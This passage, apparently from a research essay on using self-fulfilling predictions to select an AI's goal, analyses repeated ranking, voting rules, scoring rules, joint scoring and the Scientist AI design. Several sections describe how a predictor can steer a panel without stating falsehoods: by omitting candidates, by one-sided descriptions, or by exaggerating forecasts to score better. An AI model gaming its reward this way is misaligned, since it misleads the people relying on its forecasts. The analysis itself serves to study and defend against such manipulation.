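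The case of two candidates comes first, because three may shrink to two. Each forecast comes true with probability 1/2, so exactly one does with probability 1/2, neither with probability 1/4 and both with probability 1/4. If both come true, the panel faces the same two candidates again. The probability *P*₂ of ending in a single choice therefore satisfies

*P*₂ = 1/2 + *P*₂/4, so *P*₂ = 2/3.

With three candidates, 12 of the 27 selection maps leave one survivor, 6 leave two, 1 leaves all three and 8 leave none. This gives

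*P*₃ = 12/27 + (6/27)(2/3) + *P*₃/27.

The first two terms add up to 16/27. Moving *P*₃/27 to the other side gives (26/27)*P*₃ = 16/27, so *P*₃ = 16/26, or about 62 percent. The chance of ending with no candidate is 1/3 with two candidates. With three, it satisfies *N*₃ = 8/27 + (6/27)(1/3) + *N*₃/27, so *N*₃ = 10/26, or about 38 percent. The two chances for three candidates add up to 1, so the process is certain to stop.

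Deference changes these figures in an unexpected way. In the next table, the panel accepts the forecast candidate with the stated probability and otherwise draws at random:

| Chance of accepting the forecast | One survivor after the first ranking | Ends in a single choice | Ends with none | Average number of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 62% | 38% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 22% | 86% | 14% | 2.9 |
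| 90% | 1% | 97% | 3% | 15 |
| 100% | 0% | Never | Never | No end |

More deferential panels take longer but are more likely to finish with one candidate, because they rarely reject every forecast at once. Only complete deference keeps the regress going forever. The model treats the candidates alike, so Low, Middle and High are equally likely to be the one that remains, and surviving is no evidence of merit.

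The figures also depend on the panel drawing new responses each time. Real rankers would bring the same habits to every round. If the panel responds to each forecast exactly as it did before, every candidate that survived the first ranking survives all the later ones. The designers could also ask again whenever no forecast comes true. With new random responses, this would guarantee a single choice, but chance would still determine which one.

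### When the ranking changes the list

Repeated ranking takes the original list as given. But deliberators who know that a ranking will follow may reach different verdicts, so the list can depend on how someone will later rank it.

Deliberation and ranking together form one larger deliberation. The predictor forecasts the final result, then the deliberators deliberate and rank, which produces the actual final result. This larger process has its own reaction map, which may have one fixed point, several or none. According to this *folding argument*, the designers still face their original problem however many rankings they add, because each addition only replaces one deliberation with a longer one.

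In the invented council, expecting a ranking can change which verdicts there are to rank. Suppose the members react to a forecast with the original map *g* when they think their verdict is final. If they know a ranking will follow, they treat their verdict as a nomination and give the forecast only half its weight. As calculated earlier, only one self-consistent verdict then remains, so no ranking is needed. But if the members work this out, they know their verdict is final after all. They give the forecast its full weight again, which brings back the three candidates and the need to rank them.

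A later ranking can also make the first deliberation worse. Two inspectors who check the same bridge may each be less thorough because they rely on the other to catch mistakes. Similarly, a council might settle for Low without much thought because it expects the panel to reject Low if it is bad. The panel, in turn, might assume that the council examined every verdict on the list carefully.

The folding argument doesn't show that the larger process must have several results. If the council would nominate the same candidates with or without a ranking, and the panel would put High first whatever it heard, the final result is High under every forecast. A ranking can therefore help, but only by making the whole process less sensitive to forecasts, which splitting the choice into two stages doesn't do by itself.

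### Deciding how to decide

Economists face a similar regress when they study people for whom thinking takes effort. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) describes a choice between $100 and an option that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person choosing doesn't know whether the number is prime. She could try to compute the answer, but she may not know whether her calculator can do it. She could buy a book of algorithms, but then she has to decide whether the book is worth the trouble. If thinking takes too much effort for her to choose perfectly between the payments, it seems inconsistent to assume that she chooses perfectly between ways of thinking about them.

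Lipman turns the regress into a search for a fixed point. The modeller starts with the available actions, adds every procedure that could reduce the person's uncertainty about them, then every procedure that could reduce her uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. Lipman asks whether some set of options is so complete that a further step adds nothing.

Going through all the finite levels is generally not enough to reach a fixed point. A procedure might begin with a computation from the first level, continue with one that is new at the second, then one that is new at the third, and so on without end. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level, so combining them all still leaves it out. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, using the transfinite numbers that mathematicians use to count past infinity, and proves that a long enough sequence reaches a fixed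 point. The proof assumes a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Without this limit, there would always be more procedures than the model's possible states could describe.

Lipman assumes that once the set is complete, the person picks whatever option seems best to her. She doesn't have to think through the infinite sequence, because only the modeller does that to describe her situation. This is encouraging for the ranking proposal, because it might also be possible to completely describe an endless series of questions about who should rank the rankers without anyone having to work through it step by step.

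But Lipman's construction requires that adding new options leaves the person's view of the old ones unchanged. That is reasonable when a modeller adds options on paper, but the deliberators may know about the later rankings, and the folding argument shows how this knowledge can change the earlier verdicts. Lipman's fixed point is also a set of options, not a choice. The choice comes from one person's perception of what is best, which the model takes as given, whereas the branch councils may have three different perceptions and a forecast may alter each of them. Finally, the proof shows that a complete model exists but not how to build it, so an AI that had to pursue the result of such a sequence would have no method of finding its goal, even though the goal was defined.

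### Rules that choose themselves

Voters sometimes use a voting rule to decide whether to keep that rule. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) notes that 53.6 percent of New Zealand voters chose to replace first-past-the-post in 1993, while 67.9 percent of British voters chose to keep it in 2011. If the deliberators could find a rule that always chose itself, it might end the regress, because using it to choose a rule would give the same rule again.

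*Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (Koray, 2000) investigates which rules pass this test. Voters judge rules by their results, so someone who prefers Middle to Low also prefers a rule that would select Middle to one that would select Low. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it chooses itself from any finite set of rules that includes it, whatever the voters' preferences. Koray considers rules that treat all options alike and select an option whenever every voter ranks it first. Among these, only dictatorships, which always follow the same voter, are universally self-selective.

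*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example of how an ordinary voting rule can fail to select itself. Under the Borda count with five options, a voter gives 4 points to her first choice, 3 to her second, and so on down to 0. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Option b wins with 9 points to 8 for a, because everyone ranks it second. A dictatorship of the first voter would select a. If the three voters use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and this dictatorship, the dictatorship wins, because two of them prefer a to b.

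Several rules can also select themselves at once. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters and four options. Plurality voting selects d, which 6 voters rank first. A run-off between the two leaders selects c, the Borda count selects a, and pairwise comparison selects b, which beats every other option by majority vote. Since each rule selects a different option, the voters rank the rules exactly as they rank the options, so every rule selects itself. Requiring a rule to select itself therefore eliminates none of the four, just as asking the deferential panel eliminates none of the three candidates.

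Koray and Slinko show that some rules other than dictatorships pass the test if their only rivals are efficient rules, which never select an option when everyone prefers another. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the original result still holds when a rule only has to beat one rival at a time. But where some option beats every other by majority vote, pairwise comparison is the only self-selective rule that respects unanimity and treats voters and options equally. The councils have such an option when all three rank Middle first. They most need a rule when each favours its own verdict and the majority's preferences form a cycle, but then they have no such option.

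Unlike the deliberators, Koray's voters also have settled preferences that forecasts don't affect. They care only about which option a rule selects, whereas deliberators might support a fair rule even when they dislike its result. Koray's test is also stricter than the designers need. Their rule has to choose itself only for these deliberators and against rivals that someone might seriously propose, so the theorem doesn't rule out a suitable rule for a particular panel.

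### Players who can reconsider

Game theorists have studied how the prospect of a later choice affects agreements made now. Suppose two players repeat a game in which each gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. They might support cooperation by threatening that if either cheats, both will cheat forever. But carrying out the threat would hurt them both, so if one cheats, they have reason to forgive it and cooperate again. If they foresee this, the threat won't deter cheating.

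Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, examine which agreements survive when the players can renegotiate them. An agreement specifies what the players will do after every possible history of the game, and neither player can gain by departing from it alone. It is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no course of play it prescribes after one history is better for both players than a course it prescribes after another. Such an agreement always exists, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the single game forever, whatever happened earlier.

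Cooperation can also survive if the punishment benefits the player who didn't cheat, since she then has no wish to call it off. In many games, though, players can sustain less cooperation when they can renegotiate. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's sufficient conditions for weakly renegotiation-proof outcomes, and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The simple argument that a weakly renegotiation-proof outcome always exists doesn't rely on that proof.

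An agreement is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and never prescribes a course of play that is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. Sometimes no agreement meets this standard, as when two firms compete by setting prices and care enough about future profits.

Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that the stronger standard may exclude too much. An agreement shouldn't fail merely because the players would prefer another one that they couldn't credibly keep. Ideally, only credible agreements could exclude others, but then determining which agreements are credible requires already knowing which ones are. The ranking proposal is circular in the same way if only a properly chosen candidate may defeat another and the ranking determines which candidate is properly chosen. Farrell and Maskin describe weaker standards that some agreement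 always meets, though they admit that the reasoning behind one of them might not convince the players.

The idea applies to the councils if "better for both players" becomes "better according to every council". If all three councils rank Middle first, they would replace Low or High with Middle, so only Middle survives reconsideration. If each council favours its own verdict, no replacement has every council's support, so all three candidates survive.

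The analogy has other weaknesses. Players live with the results of an agreement and can refuse to change it, but the councils belong to alternative courses of events and never meet. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their concepts suit games with more than two players, because smaller groups might renegotiate without the others. Under the cyclical rankings, two of the three councils could always agree to replace the current candidate with another.

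### Where could the rankings stop?

If the designers stop the process once successive rankings agree, the agreement may be due to chance, since even random rankings will agree eventually. A panel that picks among three candidates at random, for instance, needs only four rankings on average to put the same candidate first twice in a row. Five in a row takes 121 rankings on average, which a hypothetical environment with vast resources could easily provide. Agreement is more informative if the designers fix the number of rankings in advance. If they hold exactly five, a random panel has only a 1 in 81 chance of putting the same candidate first every time.

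Even then, deferential panels can agree five times because they hear the same forecast each time. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that errors make a self-judging process more likely to stop too soon, because it stays in any stable state it reaches. Agreement among panels that heard different forecasts would be better evidence, since it would show that the forecasts made no difference.

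One commenter on that post suggested improving a set of values only until another round would take more effort than the improvement is worth. The deliberators would find this hard to apply. Nobody runs their rankings, so an extra round takes only the predictor's effort. To estimate the round's benefit, the deliberators would also need to know how much better one candidate is than another, which the rankings are supposed to determine.

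Alternatively, later rankings might become less sensitive to forecasts. Suppose panels give the candidates points, and each can change the previous scores by at most half as much as the panel before it. If the second panel can move a score by up to 1 point, all the revisions together can move it by at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 points.

A candidate that leads by more than 4 points after the first ranking will stay ahead even if its own score falls by 2 and a rival's rises by 2, so the revisions can't change the winner even if they go on forever.

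*Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell 2021) shows a comparable result for people who are unsure which decision theory is right, unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on. Under certain conditions, the successive levels converge on a definite value for every option. One condition is that values measure how much better one option is than another, as points do, so the deliberators would first need a shared scale, which their rankings don't provide.

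If panels only vote, declining sensitivity to the forecast can end the regress with a different winner than low sensitivity from the start would. In the panel that divides 45, 35 and 20 percent between High, Middle and Low, all three candidates survive if a quarter of the members follow the forecast. If only an eighth follow it in the second ranking, Low drops out. In the third, a sixteenth follow it, and Low's supporters have to vote for High or Middle. If they prefer Middle, Middle has 55 percent of the votes before any forecast and wins whichever candidate the panel hears will win. If only a sixteenth had followed the forecast from the start, the first ranking would have chosen High. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether they were sensitive enough at first to need more rankings.

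There may be little reason to expect later panels to be less sensitive to forecasts. They would understand the influence of forecasts better, but they would also be choosing among candidates that earlier panels had accepted when those candidates were forecast. The parity objection also applies to any method of making the third panel less sensitive than the first.

A rule that selects itself is a more attractive place to stop the regress because the deliberators themselves apply it. But when several rules select themselves, whichever is already in use remains, so whoever chooses the initial rule may determine the result. The British and New Zealand referendums started from each country's existing voting system, whereas a hypothetical panel has no starting rule unless its designers provide one.

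The designers could also impose a stop from outside, for example by allowing one ranking and settling any remaining tie with a rule written in advance. This reliably ends the process. An outside commitment can also make other agreements stable. Farrell and Maskin report that de Marzo studied players who could always insist on returning to their original agreement because a social norm supported it. In one class of two-player games, players who were patient enough could then achieve every outcome in which both do better than they could guarantee alone.

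But if a rule from outside the deliberation ends the regress, the part of the choice it settles doesn't have the deliberators' authority. That matters little if the surviving candidates are nearly equivalent, such as shares of 0.50 and 0.51. If Low and High both survive, however, the designers' rule decides whether later generations receive nothing or everything.

### Could the deliberators choose the stop?

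The designers may want to delegate the stopping rule too. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog, makes a similar case for delegating decision theory. Christiano suggests using idealized reflection to evaluate actions directly instead of possible worlds. If *U*′(*a*) is how good a person would judge action *a* to be after reflection, the AI can choose the action with the highest expected *U*′(*a*). The person can work out the correct decision theory while she reflects, so the designers don't have to commit to one beforehand.

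Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat, but argues that it isn't. A capable AI could do whatever work a person would do to answer the question, and it could act sensibly while still uncertain about her answer. She would have to reflect well enough to understand what actions lead to, but she would need to be only as wise as the AI. Even if a consequence makes an action good, it can't guide the AI's choice unless the AI can anticipate that she would approve.

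By the same reasoning, the designers could tell the AI to end the regress however the deliberators would end it after reflection. This is reasonable if the deliberators would reach one conclusion that the AI doesn't yet know, but less helpful if any of several conclusions would come true if forecast. Suppose the council would rate building durable stores at 0.9 if the predictor forecast High and at 0.1 if it forecast Low. An AI that gave each possibility a probability of one half would calculate an expected rating of 0.5. But the rating depends on which forecast the AI makes, so the expected rating has no definite meaning until the AI selects a forecast.

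Delegation also needs a starting point that isn't itself delegated. Christiano accepts that a successful AI must already be able to reason about expected values, and that redefining what it should value doesn't remove this practical problem. It is also uncertain whether advanced AI would be built to calculate an expected value for every action, or whether maximizing *U*′ would organize such a system as well as maximizing the value of outcomes would. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but isn't convinced that delegation is impossible. The deliberators could likewise choose among stopping rules, but the designers would first have to specify which deliberators make that choice and which forecast, if any, they hear.

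## What does the predictor still control when the deliberators rank?

Deliberators who rank the self-consistent verdicts can choose only among those they know about. In the proposal's basic form, the predictor finds these verdicts, describes them and forecasts which one will win. It can influence the result at each step without making a false statement.

### The list and the descriptions

The predictor can sometimes choose the winner by leaving out the one candidate that would beat it. When each branch council favours its own verdict, High beats Low, Low beats Middle and Middle beats High, each by two votes to one. Suppose all three councils vote on whatever list the predictor supplies. If it omits Middle, High wins. If it omits Low, Middle wins, and if it omits High, Low wins.

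Agreement among the councils doesn't prevent this. If all three rank Middle first but the list omits it, they must choose between Low and High. The Middle and High councils prefer High, so it wins by two votes to one. If only the listed branches can vote, omitting Middle also removes its council's vote, and the other two councils tie.

The omission may not be deliberate, because a predictor that searches by gradual correction misses Middle unless it starts exactly there. Rankers can test a listed forecast by working out how the council would respond to it, but they can't tell from the list whether a forecast is missing.

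Descriptions also matter when the ranking is close. In the invented panel, where High leads Middle by 45 percent to 35, Middle overtakes High if just over 5 percent of the members switch. An accurate but one-sided account of High might persuade that many to switch.

A description can also leave too much open. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who compares restaurants without specifying what to order at each. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal can then lead the diner to order something cheaper. Similarly, "set everything aside for later generations" doesn't specify who looks after the resources or when anyone may use them. A predictor that fills in these details affects how the members rank High, and perhaps also what the AI does if High wins.

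### Which correct ranking?

If a quarter of the panel's members follow the forecast, telling the panel that any one of the three candidates will win makes that candidate win. The predictor can therefore bring about any of the three results and be right every time.

Asking what the panel would choose without hearing a forecast removes the predictor's freedom to choose among correct forecasts, but only if the panel can't work out the forecast for itself. Otherwise, the result depends on why the predictor reports one correct forecast rather than another. Designers might hope that rewarding accuracy would at least keep the predictor honest.

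### Does rewarding accuracy produce self-consistent forecasts?

For the invented council, only Low, Middle and High have no error, so a predictor that minimizes its error lists only self-consistent verdicts.

For probability forecasts, however, a scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest forecast gets a better expected score than any other when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee generally fails when forecasts do affect outcomes. Their theorem assumes that the scoring rule is strictly proper and twice-differentiable. It also assumes that outcomes respond to forecasts in a smooth way chosen at random, with no exact response or rate of change having positive probability. Under these assumptions, the best-scoring forecast has probability zero of being self-consistent, unless it rules out some outcome.

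Suppose the panel is choosing between Middle and High, and puts High first with probability 0.6 + 0.25*p* when it is told that High's chance is *p*. The only self-consistent prediction is 0.8, which has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the predictor announces 0.95 instead, High's chance rises to about 0.84 and the expected squared error falls to about 0.149. The predictor therefore improves its score by overstating High's chance by about 11 percentage points.

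The improvement comes from making the panel more predictable. Raising the forecast from 0.80 to 0.81 makes it slightly inaccurate, which adds less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error because an inaccuracy adds only its square. But it also brings High closer to certainty, which reduces the expected error by about 0.0015. At a self-consistent forecast, some small exaggeration therefore almost always reduces the expected error.

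Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how large the inaccuracy can be. Let *f*(*p*) be the true probabilities after the forecast *p*, and let *L* be the most that *f* can change per unit of change in the forecast. Under a quadratic score, which works like squared error, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

‖*f*(*p*) − *p*‖ ≤ *L*‖*p* − *u*‖,

where *u* gives every outcome the same probability and the double bars measure distance. With two outcomes, the error in either probability is at most *L* times the forecast's distance from one half. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, which is exactly the predictor's error. A panel that is harder to influence therefore gives the predictor less reason to mislead it.

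### A preference for predictable verdicts

As with Heitzig's startup, a score can also favour one self-consistent forecast over another. In Armstrong's simulation, the forecasts −2 and 4 are both self-consistent on average, but the outcome varies around that average. The expected squared error, or *loss*, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome:

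| Forecast | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss | Self-consistent on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 | No |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | Yes |

At −2 and 4 the loss is just the variance, which is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. So −2 scores much better, only because outcomes vary less there. −2.5 scores better still, although it isn't self-consistent. When Armstrong limited the oracle to whole numbers from −5 to 5, it settled on −2 in 50.3 percent of 1,000 runs and on −3 in the rest, so about half its answers were not self-consistent. Gradual correction can instead lead to 4, the worst of the four forecasts by this measure, because 4 is stable and −2 isn't.

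A similar preference would count against Middle. Suppose the council's verdict varies around *g*(*s*), or the predictor is unsure how a very long discussion will end. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so the verdict can't vary if its average is exactly 0 or 1, but it can at Middle. If the standard deviation there is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.01, compared with 0 at Low and High. A predictor that lists only the best-scoring forecasts would omit Middle, even when all three councils rank it first.

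Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for probability forecasts. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast that is an average of other self-consistent forecasts never scores best. For example, with the deferential panel, certainty about Low, Middle or High scores better than the even lottery, so the predictor would avoid the lottery however fair the members thought it.

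A different scoring rule helps only partly. With two outcomes, some rules can keep the inaccuracy below any chosen limit, provided the designers know how strongly the response can depend on the forecast. But these rules penalise misreports very unevenly. If *L* is 0.5 and the limit is 0.01, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalises a small misreport near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as one near one half. They show that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem. Such a rule would also still favour the highest or lowest self-consistent forecast.

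With three outcomes (here Low, Middle and High), no proper scoring rule can make the inaccuracy as small as the designers like. The designers could have the panel vote on two candidates at a time, but when the majority's preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes decides the winner.

The designers could also stop rewarding the predictor for its influence. Gradual correction does this by adjusting each forecast toward the last response without trying to make the response more predictable. But the result depends on the starting point, and the search still doesn't find Middle. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the incentive to use this influence can return unnoticed. Designers who try many ways of training a predictor and keep the most accurate one may select a predictor that exploits its influence.

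### Checking the whole range

If there are few possible verdicts, checking them all is the simplest protection against omissions. A continuous range can also be manageable, for example when the designers know that the slope of the council's reaction map stays between −1.5 and 1.5. Changing the forecast by 0.005 then changes the gap between verdict and forecast by at most 0.0125. If the gap at a forecast is larger than that, no self-consistent verdict lies within 0.005 of the forecast.

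Testing the 101 forecasts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 rules out all shares except those up to 0.015, between 0.475 and 0.525, and at least 0.985. The council sets aside less than forecast when the forecast is just below the middle range, and more than forecast when it is just above, so that range must contain a self-consistent verdict. The check would therefore reveal if anyone left Middle off the list.

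The method becomes impractical for more complex verdicts. If a verdict consisted of ten shares instead of one, the same grid would have more than 100 billion billion points, and a utility function could be far more complicated than ten shares. The designers can still define the list as whatever an exhaustive search in the hypothetical environment would find. But the AI then has to estimate the result of a search that nobody runs, so the predictor's errors and preferences could affect the list again.

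Several predictors could each propose candidates. Middle gets listed if any one of them finds it, and the rankers can reject false candidates by testing them. If each of three predictors misses Middle one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if all three search by gradual correction, they will almost certainly all miss it. Adding predictors also doesn't settle which self-consistent ranking to report. If one forecasts Low and another forecasts High, each forecast may be correct if it is the only one the panel hears.

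### Making predictors compete

Hudson gives predictors a reason to correct each other. A decision maker asks what would happen under each available action, then takes the action whose forecast she likes best. Each conditional forecast assumes a particular action, so it can't change its own outcome by changing her choice. But the forecasts together can still influence which action she takes, and nobody observes what would have happened under the actions she rejects.

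Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm. The first of two actions leads to a good outcome half the time, and the second a quarter of the time. A single predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action succeeds only a fifth of the time, she takes the second and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56. She never discovers the lie because she never tries the first action. A predictor could misrepresent Middle in the same way if the consequences of an even split were hard to forecast.

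Under a joint scoring rule, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. If the decision maker takes an action with more predictable results, equally accurate predictors all gain the same amount and the gains cancel out, so none of them has a reason to steer her towards that action.

Hudson's theorem covers two or more predictors and a decision maker who considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. Honest forecasting by every predictor is an equilibrium, so none of them gains by being the only one to lie. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. The predictors also have nothing to gain by lying about the other actions.

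Suppose a panel with a settled preference for Middle uses this method. If both predictors make Middle look worse than it is, either can gain by switching to an honest forecast. The panel believes the more favourable forecast and chooses Middle, and the honest predictor outscores its rival. If one predictor exaggerates the merits of Low so much that the panel chooses it, the other can forecast Low honestly and score higher once the outcome is known. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule gives this protection.

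The theorem assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, and a decision maker who can rank all prospects consistently. A list of three candidates meets the first condition. The branch councils with a cyclical majority fail the second, because the majority has no most preferred candidate for the predictors to reveal.

All the predictors must also have access to the true probabilities. If one has no information and always gives every outcome the same probability, its logarithmic score never changes, so subtracting that score no longer cancels the other predictor's gain from steering the decision. Two copies of one model would have more similar information, but they would probably also overlook the same candidates.

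Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true outcome probabilities, and training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without competition, models became most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy improved across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

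In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced this behaviour faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results support the theory, but choosing among eight actions with known probabilities is far simpler than choosing between complete plans for the world's resources.

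The method could also work without a list of candidates. Hudson shows that the decision maker can split a large set of actions in half, ask what would happen if she ended up choosing from each half, and repeat with the half she prefers. For 1,024 possible verdicts, this takes ten comparisons. A panel could search every share this way, including 0.3, so no predictor could hide Middle by leaving it out.

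### Forecasts that nobody can score

Hudson's method requires someone to observe what happens after the decision. If the AI adopts High, people could eventually compare the resulting world with the forecasts, but by then the AI would already have committed the resources, and some effects might take centuries to appear.

The more serious problem is that the AI acts on a forecast of what the panel would choose, so the panel doesn't make the decision itself. A predictor that favoured Low could accurately describe the consequences of all three candidates and then falsely predict that the panel would choose Low. The AI would act on Low, and the consequences would match the predictor's description, so later observations wouldn't expose the false forecast.

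Forecasts of the verdicts have the same problem, since nobody runs the council either. A joint scoring rule compares how well two predictors forecast an outcome, so it works only if the outcome becomes known.

Designers who could emulate people might run some shorter deliberations and score the predictors' forecasts of them. If they ran a random one in a hundred week-long discussions, and the predictors couldn't tell which would be run, the predictors would have an incentive to be accurate about all of them. But the full deliberation could never be in the sample, and the predictors could recognize it by its length. Hudson warns that a model trained only on cases it can't influence may still behave differently once it has influence. Good forecasts of week-long discussions would therefore be limited evidence of honesty about the final verdict.

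Scoring predictors by their agreement wouldn't solve this, because two predictors that both report Low agree just as much as two that both report High. Proof might be a better substitute for observation. Anyone can check that the invented council sets aside half when it hears 0.5, because the formula is known. Once someone has specified emulated people and their environment exactly, what those people would conclude is also a mathematical fact. Predictors could offer proofs of their forecasts and earn points by finding mistakes in each other's proofs.

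But proving what people would decide after centuries of discussion might be as hard as running the discussion. Most forecasts would probably rest on plausible reasoning that nobody could fully check. For these, the designers would have to rely on how they had built the predictor. They could, for instance, train one that has no stake in the outcome.

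## Can a rule fixed in advance do better than the deliberators' ranking?

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome would find three correct forecasts for the council, so something else has to choose among them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give such choices to a separate program that follows criteria people can write down and check beforehand. For the council, such a rule would select Low, Middle or High without consulting the deliberators at that point.

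### Separating the forecast from the choice

The design, called Scientist AI, has two main parts. The Predictor estimates how likely statements are from a fixed body of data. Its training rewards it for matching the probabilities that the data support, not for what happens when people use its answers. The Scaffold is code that sends questions to the Predictor and selects which answers to release. People who later observe the effects of an answer can add them to the data for a new round of training, but those effects never change the reward of the Predictor that produced the answer.

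The Predictor treats a released answer as something that the Scaffold sets from outside. It can therefore estimate what would happen if the Scaffold released any particular forecast, without having to choose among the forecasts that would come true. In the council's case, the Predictor would learn the reaction map, and the Scaffold would look for the points where the map meets the diagonal. Bengio and colleagues call a forecast *q* that statement *y* is true, given *x*, consistent if

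*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*)).

Here *Q* is the Predictor's estimate, *Q̃* is the released answer, and "do" means the Scaffold sets that answer. This is the fixed-point condition for a self-consistent verdict, applied to a probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several consistent forecasts, or none. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right is accurate once announced. When no forecast is consistent, the Scaffold can release one that is as close to consistent as possible.

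This separation removes the reward for making a panel more predictable. Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, but Bengio and colleagues argue this is unlikely because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones. For example, a Predictor that screens a chatbot's messages might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before it contributed to widespread harm. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a Predictor makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

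With verdicts, however, one false forecast that the council will reach Low could give the AI the wrong goal. By the same rough calculation, one Predictor in a hundred would make that error. The argument is therefore much less reassuring for the council than for the chatbot's users, unless an error of that size is very rare.

### Choosing by predicted harm

Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria for every choice, including any choice among several consistent forecasts. Acceptable criteria include the Predictor's training score, its calibration on existing data, its results on a fixed set of tests, how closely a forecast satisfies the consistency condition, and how likely a designated harm would be if the Scaffold released that forecast.

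Most of these can't separate Low, Middle and High. Training scores, calibration and test results assess the Predictor, and the same Predictor finds all three candidates. Each candidate also satisfies the consistency condition exactly. That leaves predicted harm, which can favour any of the three, depending on what the designers count as harm. The probabilities below are invented, and assume that the two kinds of shortage never happen together:

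| Designated harm | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later generations run out of essentials | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| People now alive run out of essentials | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| Either group runs out | 61% | 20% | 61% |

The Scaffold selects High if only later generations count, Low if only people now alive count, and Middle if both do. Anyone can audit the rule in each case, but whoever defined the harm has already decided how to weigh the two groups.

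Bengio and colleagues agree that people have to make this decision, which they call a very difficult normative question and do not resolve. A definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure, they say, would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition doesn't have to be perfect because in their framework it affects only the safety check on released answers and the analysis of the system. A definition used to select an AI's goal would have to be better. With three candidates, the worst result of a flawed definition is choosing the wrong one of the three, but among millions of utility functions, the one with the lowest predicted harm may be the one whose harms the definition fails to cover.

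The designers could instead use predicted harm only as a veto. In Scientist AI, the Scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set threshold compared with giving no answer. A bad verdict can therefore pass if giving no answer would be nearly as bad. Suppose the council sets aside 0.3 when it hears no forecast, and later generations then have a 20 percent chance of running out. If a forecast of Low raises that chance to 60 percent, the log-odds rise by about 1.8, and a threshold of 1 blocks the forecast. But if the council would have saved almost nothing without a forecast, and the chance was already 55 percent, the log-odds would rise by only about 0.2 and the forecast would pass.

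Bengio and colleagues note that this check assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where not answering is risky need separate analysis. An AI waiting for a goal may be such a case, because it has nothing to pursue if the Scaffold blocks every candidate.

### Reporting a set instead of a single verdict

Heitzig proposes a rule for the Scaffold that doesn't require a definition of harm. If a system can choose among several self-fulfilling answers, it might learn to use that choice for its own ends, such as making the world easier to predict. Heitzig removes the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. The oracle the founder consults about her startup then doesn't have to choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

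Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set *C*. Requiring *f*(*C*) to be one of the values in *C* would still leave the oracle to choose between {0.1} and {0.9}, which both meet the requirement and have no value in common. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information. People may also act on only part of the answer. An investor who hears "0.1 to 0.9" might plan for the upper half, and the requirement doesn't cover what happens then.

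Heitzig calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if it meets a stricter condition:

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

The right-hand side consists of the reactions to every subset *C*′ of *C*. When people act on any part of the answer, the result is a value in the answer, and every value in the answer arises this way.

The operator *F* maps any set to the collection of reactions to all its subsets, so the strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of *F*. A larger set has more subsets, so adding values to *C* never removes values from *F*(*C*). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operator has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it does not require continuity, and it identifies a particular fixed point rather than showing only that one exists. Heitzig's rule is to report the least fixed point.

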